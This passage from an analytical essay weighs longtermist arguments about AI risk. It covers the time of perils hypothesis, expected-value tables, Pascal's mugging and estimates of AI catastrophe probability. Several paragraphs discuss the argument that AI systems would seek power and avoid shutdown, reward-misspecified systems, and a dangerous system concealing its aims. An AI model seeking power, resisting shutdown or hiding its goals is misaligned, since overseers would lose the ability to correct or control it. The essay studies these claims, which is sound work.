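Thorstad answered the AI argument more directly in an October 2025 interview on the podcast Into AI Safety. He called the time of perils hypothesis "very convenient" for people who need it, and said that anyone who expects AI to remove all other risks has to explain where AI would get such powers. He thinks the explanation is always some form of the singularity hypothesis.

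In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad criticises the claim that AI systems will improve their own intelligence at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs equally strong evidence, and that a period of fast growth is not enough. For example, a well-known model from 1960 extrapolated the growth of the world's population and predicted that it would become infinite by 2026, but the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites shows it levelling off at around 11 billion.

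He also argues that good ideas become harder to find once people have found the easy ones. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Computer chips kept improving at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014 only because companies greatly increased their research spending as its productivity fell eighteenfold. Harris notes that even a small decline in productivity becomes substantial when it compounds over many cycles of self-improvement.

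By autumn 2026, AI systems had settled famous open problems in mathematics and were doing a growing share of research at the laboratories that build them. It therefore no longer seems extraordinary that AI could speed up its own development. Some forecasters expected AI to match the best human researchers within a couple of years, while others expected full automation to take until about 2040. This does not establish the sustained acceleration that Thorstad doubts, because harder problems could still offset the additional research effort.

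The time of perils hypothesis may not depend on that acceleration. Thorstad calculates that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. That is too slow for the explosion he is criticising, but it would fit easily into a perilous period of two centuries. In the interview, he fairly objected to people who retreat to a "weak" singularity hypothesis, since it is a different claim and needs its own defence. But defending the AI route only requires showing that AI will eventually be able to monitor weapons, stop pandemics and contain other AI systems, not that it will gain these abilities suddenly.

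### When a small credence is enough

Someone who doubts the hypothesis may still have to give it a lot of weight. Take the earlier example of an action that cuts this century's 20% risk by a tenth, with a perilous period of two centuries. It is worth 0.1v if risk never falls and 160v if risk falls to 0.01%. A person with 1% credence in the fall should value the action at

0.99 × 0.1v + 0.01 × 160v ≈ 1.7v,

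and almost all of that comes from the case they consider unlikely. The table repeats the calculation for other credences and other levels of post-peril risk.

| Credence in the hypothesis | Risk falls to 0.01% per century | Risk falls to one in a million | Risk falls to one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16v | 1,600v | 1,600,000v |
| 1% | 1.7v | 160v | 160,000v |
| 0.01% | 0.12v | 1.7v | 1,600v |
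| 0.00038% | 0.1v | 0.16v | 61v |

*Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a credence of 5% or 10% that AI, space settlement or an unforeseen development will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the author replied that the figure was a subjective judgement. The assumed level of risk after the perilous period matters just as much as this credence, but people discuss it less. At 1% credence, the action is worth less than two centuries like this one if risk falls to 0.01%, and 160 centuries if it falls to one in a million.

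If post-peril risk is 0.01% per century, civilization would last a million years on average. At one in a million per century, it would last 100 million years, but that risk is a hundred times lower than Ord's estimate of natural risk. The two right-hand columns are therefore justified only if an aligned AI would reduce natural risks as well as keep people from destroying themselves. If the perilous period lasts ten centuries instead of two, the 1.7v in the table drops to about 0.4v.

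The table also assumes that the action works equally well whether or not the hypothesis is true. Suppose a safety programme would reduce risk if dangerous technologies keep arriving, but would make no difference if AI ends the danger. Multiplying its average effect by the average value of the future would then overstate the programme's value, because that average includes the long future that follows if AI ends the danger, which the programme does not affect.

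#### How low the credence can reasonably go

Thorstad wrote in a forum discussion that, without a positive argument for the hypothesis, people should give it a probability below one in a million. Under the hypothesis, risk has recently risen, will soon drop almost to nothing and will then stay there forever, which is an unusual path for any quantity to follow.

One commenter replied that the alternatives are surprising too. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and the chance of surviving 3,000 centuries at 20% risk per century is about one in 10^291. Anyone who thinks the risk is 20% now must therefore believe it jumped recently, and the commenter saw no reason to think it was much more likely to stay high than to come back down.

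Another participant answered that only a quick, deep and lasting fall helps the pessimist. If large changes in risk are rare, present conditions will probably persist, and if risk oscillates, any fall will be temporary. The first commenter accepted that such considerations might lower the credence to between one in ten and one in a thousand, but not to one in 100,000. At a credence of one in a thousand, the action in the table would be worth about 0.3v if risk falls to 0.01%, and 16v if it falls to one in a million.

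The second participant doubted the value of arguing from the general shapes of curves, because this leaves out technology, which drives the risk. This seems right. To judge later risk, it is more useful to ask whether AI can contain other AI systems, and whether one group will be able to use it that way, than how often quantities in nature rise and fall.

Uncertainty about a constant risk matters here, as it did in the growth models. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% annual chance of extinction. At that rate, humanity has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought the rate was at least ten times too high. If we give equal credence to annual rates of 0.1% and 0.01%, the chance of surviving that long rises to about 18%.

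### Surviving without a good future

So far, this report has treated the value of the future as depending on how long civilization lasts and how large it grows. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that futures in which civilization survives may also differ greatly in quality, and that people alive now can influence which one happens. They reject maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximizing the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, as a guide for people concerned with the long-term future.

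They divide the value of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript x marks these quantities when someone takes the action, and b marks them when they do nothing useful. The action's value is then

(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b).

The first term is the existential impact, which comes from making catastrophe less likely. The second is the trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if catastrophe is avoided.

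In their example, terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with biological weapons, and governments are considering a strong world government that would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also lock in authoritarian control and make civilization 5% less valuable at all future times. Its existential impact is +1% of the future's value and its trajectory impact is −5%, so following Maxipok would mean creating the world government despite a net loss of 4%.

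The example raises a difficulty for the idea that AI could end the time of perils, because one of the main proposals for doing so is a single body with power over everyone. Creating such a body could still do more good than harm. If it removed a 20% extinction risk, the gain would outweigh the 5% loss, and if it also lowered risk in later centuries, the gain could be much larger.

Maxipok would still be a good guide if nearly all futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi consider several reasons to expect this. Bostrom suggested that any sufficiently good civilization might eventually find the best path. They reply that a dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments that could change their mind. Value might also have an upper limit, so that a hundred billion happy people would already be close to the best outcome.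 But it is hard to believe that suffering has a similar limit, and without one, bad futures could differ enormously from each other. MacAskill and Assadi add that groups with different values may divide up space, in which case the outcome could fall anywhere between worthless and ideal, depending on how much each group controls.

These differences matter for the long term only if they last. Researchers at Forethought expect that AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and that whoever first settles a star system could defend it against much stronger attackers. They consider such a lock-in of values and institutions at least as likely this century as extinction. An AI that could keep risk low by enforcing a ban on weapons for a million years could also enforce a bad constitution for that long.

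Trajectory changes can be worth as much as reductions in risk. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% raises the expected value of the future by 2.5%. Making every century 5% better raises it by twice as much, whether or not risk later falls. It is much harder to know whether anyone can bring about a lasting 5% improvement, and an estimate that assigns a fixed value V to survival leaves out that possibility.

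## Deciding how much weight small probabilities get

Several of the estimates so far get most of their value from scenarios that the estimator considers unlikely. If someone has 1% credence that risk will fall after advanced AI, nearly all of their estimate comes from that 1%. Bostrom's argument still produces huge numbers when the chance of making a difference is 10^-20. Expected value reasoning allows this however small the probability is. Many people who accept such reasoning at 1% would reject it at one in a quadrillion, and some critics think the case for reducing AI risk is among the gambles those people would refuse.

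### Pascal's mugging

The standard example of such a gamble comes from *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3^^^^3 is vastly larger still.

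Yudkowsky worried that even if bigger threats are less believable, their probability may not fall fast enough to offset their size. Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, halves a hypothesis's prior probability for each extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. A very short program can describe 3^^^^3, so the number of lives grows far faster than the probability shrinks. An agent that followed this rule and maximized expected value would pay. Yudkowsky said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay, but he could not say which part of the reasoning was wrong.

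In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion (10^-16) chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes. The mugger promises him 10^18 extra happy days in return. The expected value of that promise is 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

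Pascal may go wrong when he assigns probabilities, before he calculates expected value. Earlier in the dialogue he turns down a large sum of money because he finds bigger promises less credible, but he then assigns the same probability to every magical promise, however large. If his credence fell in proportion to the size of the promise, no promise would be large enough to persuade him. Yudkowsky's version is a reason to doubt that credence should always fall that fast.

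In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the philosopher Dylan Balfour replaces the magic in the original Pascal's mugging with research on existential risk. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a secret group is about to release a plague. According to the stranger, the brewery that made Pascal's beer is also developing the only vaccine but is £2 short on its electricity bill, so Pascal can save humanity by buying the stranger a pint. Pascal gives the plague a one-in-a-billion chance and the rest of the story one in a million, for a combined probability of 10^-15. If 10^16 future lives are at stake (Bostrom's lowest estimate), buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation.

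Pascal objects that humanity will probably go extinct later anyway. He puts the chance at 99%, which still leaves an expected gain of a tenth of a life, or 2,000 days if a life has 20,000. (The dialogue mistakenly gives 200.) Thorstad's constant 20% risk per century would reduce the gain much more. With Balfour's population of a billion, it leaves about four billion expected future lives, and the expected gain from the pint falls to roughly two hours of life.

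The mugger adds that every action carries some tiny risk of extinction. Driving to one shop might mean colliding with an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers with an equally silly story about the other shop, whose orange packaging might make a future leader irritable, and hopes that the two risks cancel out. The mugger replies that they will not cancel exactly, and that with so much at stake, any difference is enough to determine which shop Pascal should choose.

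### Three different probabilities

People often reply that AI risk cannot be a Pascal's mugging because the chance of catastrophe is high. This confuses three quantities:

- p, the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.
- q, the probability that the future would otherwise be enormous, with some very large number of lives L.
- m, the amount by which a particular action lowers p.

If eight billion people are alive now, the action saves about

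m × (8 billion + q × L)

lives in expectation. The only role p has here is to set a ceiling, since an action cannot remove more risk than there is. Suppose astronomers gave an asteroid a 50% chance of destroying the Earth, and a stranger offered to deflect it by humming in exchange for a drink. The danger would be real, but the offer would still be a mugging because m is minute.

The worry about q is separate. If L is 10^52, Bostrom's largest total, and m is one in a hundred million, then even a q of 10^-30 means the action still saves 10^14 lives in expectation. Nearly all of those lives are in a future that the person making the estimate is practically certain will not happen. A high p does not make that future more likely, and if it reflects a belief that dangerous technologies will keep arriving, it makes q smaller.

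### How likely an AI catastrophe is

Estimates of p range widely, partly because people are estimating different events. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The paper also reports how the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered an adapted version of the question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, which probably reflects who chooses to attend.

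In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives their median forecasts for 2100 as 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10% if it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. These experts should consider extinction less likely, since it would require far more deaths. But the question leaves out a permanent loss of control in which few people die.

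Some researchers at AI companies give higher figures. In September 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment science put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites an estimate of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI. He also cites Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly gave a figure of 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

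Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such numbers have no data behind them and sound more scientific than they are. There is indeed no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, but that is no reason to put the chance near zero. These estimates differ by only a factor of 35, whereas disagreements about m can easily reach a factor of a thousand, and Bostrom's totals for the future differ by 36 powers of ten.

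#### Thorstad's challenge to the power-seeking argument

A leading argument for a high p is that AI systems with many different goals will seek power, because power helps with almost any goal, and that some will end up disempowering humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks this fails to separate claims of very different strength. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people and the law. The argument depends on a stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain values so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

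Researchers have trained systems with goals nobody wanted. One system, rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these were simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

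That is weak evidence about behaviour. Thorstad himself observes that a system that aimed to disempower people would gain nothing by announcing it, so a dangerous system might give the same answer. His better point is that the step from ignoring chests to overthrowing humanity is large and needs its own argument.

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to show mathematically that agents tend to avoid being shut down. They considered every way of swapping around the values an agent gives to different outcomes, and proved that most of the resulting agents prefer to keep their options open, which shutdown would prevent. Thorstad doubts that counting swaps reveals much about the agents people will actually build. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of swaps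 that favour crime, but it does not make him any more likely to commit a crime.

He also imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. By the same counting argument, most agents would choose to go there. Either Dreamland is an easy fix for the danger, or a sophisticated agent would treat all those states as much the same, in which case the argument proves little about shutdown either.

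*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes Thorstad's earlier work on these theorems as primarily negative, because it finds that the power-seeking claim lacks support but doesn't offer a full case against it. The same is true of the 2026 paper. Someone whose estimate of p rested mainly on this argument should lower that estimate, though Thorstad does not say by how much. If p fell from 10% to 0.1%, even a programme that eliminated the risk would lower p by only 0.1 percentage points.

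### When people act on small probabilities

Gregory Lewis, in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, proposes that a risk of one in a million or more should never raise worries about Pascal's mugging, because people routinely act on such risks. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failures cause a fatal crash in fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still train for engine failures, and people consider this reasonable.

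Voting works in a similar way. The chance of casting the deciding vote among n voters is roughly between 1/n and 10/n, so in an electorate of over ten million it is below one in a million. But the result affects everyone in the country. As the electorate grows, the chance falls about as fast as the number of people affected rises, so a vote's expected benefit to the country does not vanish.

A commenter on Lewis's post suggests that how well a probability is grounded matters more than how small it is. Voting models and asteroid surveys can support a one-in-a-trillion estimate, whereas Pascal made his numbers up. Another commenter says that grounding is the difficulty with AI, because the chance that a year of someone's safety research prevents a catastrophe might be the product of five guesses, each of which could be wrong by a factor of ten.

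Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues for discounting poorly grounded estimates. He treats a claim about impact as a noisy measurement and combines it with a prior belief about how much good actions usually do. In the simplest version, with everything measured in powers of ten above a typical action,

adjusted estimate = claimed estimate × s² ÷ (s² + e²),

where s is how widely the true merits of actions vary and e is the likely error in the claim. Suppose s is 1 and someone claims that a project is 10^10 times better than a typical one. If e is 5, the adjusted estimate is 0.4 powers of ten, or about two and a half times better. If e is 1, it is still 10^5 times better. Better evidence can therefore rescue a big claim, while making the claim bigger helps much less. With e still at 5, a claim of 10^20 comes out at only about six times better than a typical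 action.

The formula assumes that actions' merits follow a bell curve when measured in powers of ten. If a few actions are millions of times better than the rest, it discounts them too heavily. Karnofsky has also said that his adjustment rules out only those existential risk charities that rely on a tiny chance of a vast payoff instead of a strong case that they will make a difference.

Yudkowsky also rejects multiplying tiny probabilities by large impacts to justify work on existential risk, partly because it makes the conclusion insensitive to evidence. He thinks that if a project has only a tiny chance of affecting humanity's fate, there should be another with a better chance. But he accepts that one donor's contribution to a large and promising effort will always have a tiny effect. He would call that contribution Pascalian only if the whole effort had a negligible chance of success.

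### Counting only people alive now

An estimate can avoid q by leaving out future generations. The figures here are illustrative, since nobody has measured how much risk a given sum removes. Suppose $1 billion of spending cuts the risk of AI killing everyone by 0.1 percentage points. A $10,000 share then cuts the risk by 10^-8, which in expectation saves 80 of the eight billion people now alive, at $125 each.

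GiveWell recently estimated that its top charities save a life for about $3,000 to $5,500. At $5,000 per life, the billion dollars would need to reduce the risk by only 0.0025 percentage points, or one in 40,000, to match that.

| Cut in risk from $1 billion | Present lives saved per $10,000 | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 80 | $125 |
| 0.0025 percentage points | 2 | $5,000 |
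| 0.0001 percentage points | 0.08 | $125,000 |

In the last row, the risk reduction is a thousand times smaller than in the first, and the spending would be competitive only if counting future lives raised its value 25-fold. If Bostrom's 10^16 lives were certain to follow, the cost would drop to about ten cents a life. At a constant 20% risk per century, with eight billion people in each century, the expected number of future lives is about 32 billion. Counting them raises the value about fivefold, far short of the 25-fold increase needed.

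Safety work might also backfire, for instance by speeding up the development of dangerous systems. If the billion dollars has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected reduction is 0.02 points, so the cost rises from $125 to $625.

Governments will pay much more to save a life than a donor choosing between charities would. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth about $4.4 trillion for the 340 million people in the United States alone. Even the programme in the last row would meet that standard, at about $3 million per American life, although it does 25 times less good per dollar than the health charities.

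In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley find that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies governments spending far more on preventing catastrophes than they do now. They also argue that democratic governments could not adopt the longtermist argument, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

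In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones compares AI with Covid-19. The United States in effect gave up about 4% of a year's output to address a mortality risk of around 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce AI risk can be justified without placing any value on future generations. His case, like Shulman and Thornley's, still depends on m, because spending that does not lower the risk is wasted.

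### If only a tiny probability is left

Someone who thinks m is very small, but relies on an unlikely and enormous future to make up for it, needs a rule for such gambles. Fanaticism is the view that any sure good is worth giving up for even a tiny chance of a large enough good. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas illustrate the problem with this view using a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than a one in 10^21 chance of working, and dies that night.

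Fanaticism is also an awkward basis for putting AI first, because a person who lets a 10^-30 chance of 10^52 lives decide the matter has to do the same for stranger projects with still larger payoffs.

The philosopher Bradley Monton defends ignoring probabilities below some threshold. Lewis illustrates a problem with this using the example of crossing the road. He estimates that failing to look both ways adds about eight in a million to the risk of injury each time. A pedestrian with a threshold of one in 100,000 would ignore that risk every day, and over 80 years would have about a one-in-five chance of being injured. Treating the 80 years as a single decision avoids the problem, but then whether a risk counts depends on how one groups decisions. The same problem arises for the $10,000 donor, whose 10^-8 reduction in risk is negligible alone, although 100,000 such donors would together reduce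 the risk by one in a thousand.

A third option is to put an upper limit on value. For example, n happy lives might be worth n/(n + 10^12), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. When n is small, each life adds about 10^-12, so even an endless future counts for no more than a trillion lives at that rate. That is still enough to matter, because the $125,000 programme would cost about $1,000 per life if a vast future were certain to follow, and about $5,000 if its probability were 20%. A 10^-30 chance of 10^52 lives, however, would add almost nothing.

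Limiting the score has a drawback when the outlook is already good. A guaranteed 10^18 lives would score 0.999999, while a gamble with a one-in-100,000 chance of leaving nobody, and otherwise 10^50 lives, would score at most 0.99999. Someone following the rule would therefore turn down the chance of a future 10^32 times larger to avoid a very small risk.

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson thinks fanaticism is easier to accept than the consequences of rejecting it. Someone who refuses the devil's final ticket must either refuse one of the trades along the way or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Wilkinson also shows that avoiding fanaticism can make choices depend on remote events that those choices cannot affect. For example, if the limit applies to all the value that has ever existed, whether to take a gamble today could depend on how many happy people lived in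 ancient Egypt.
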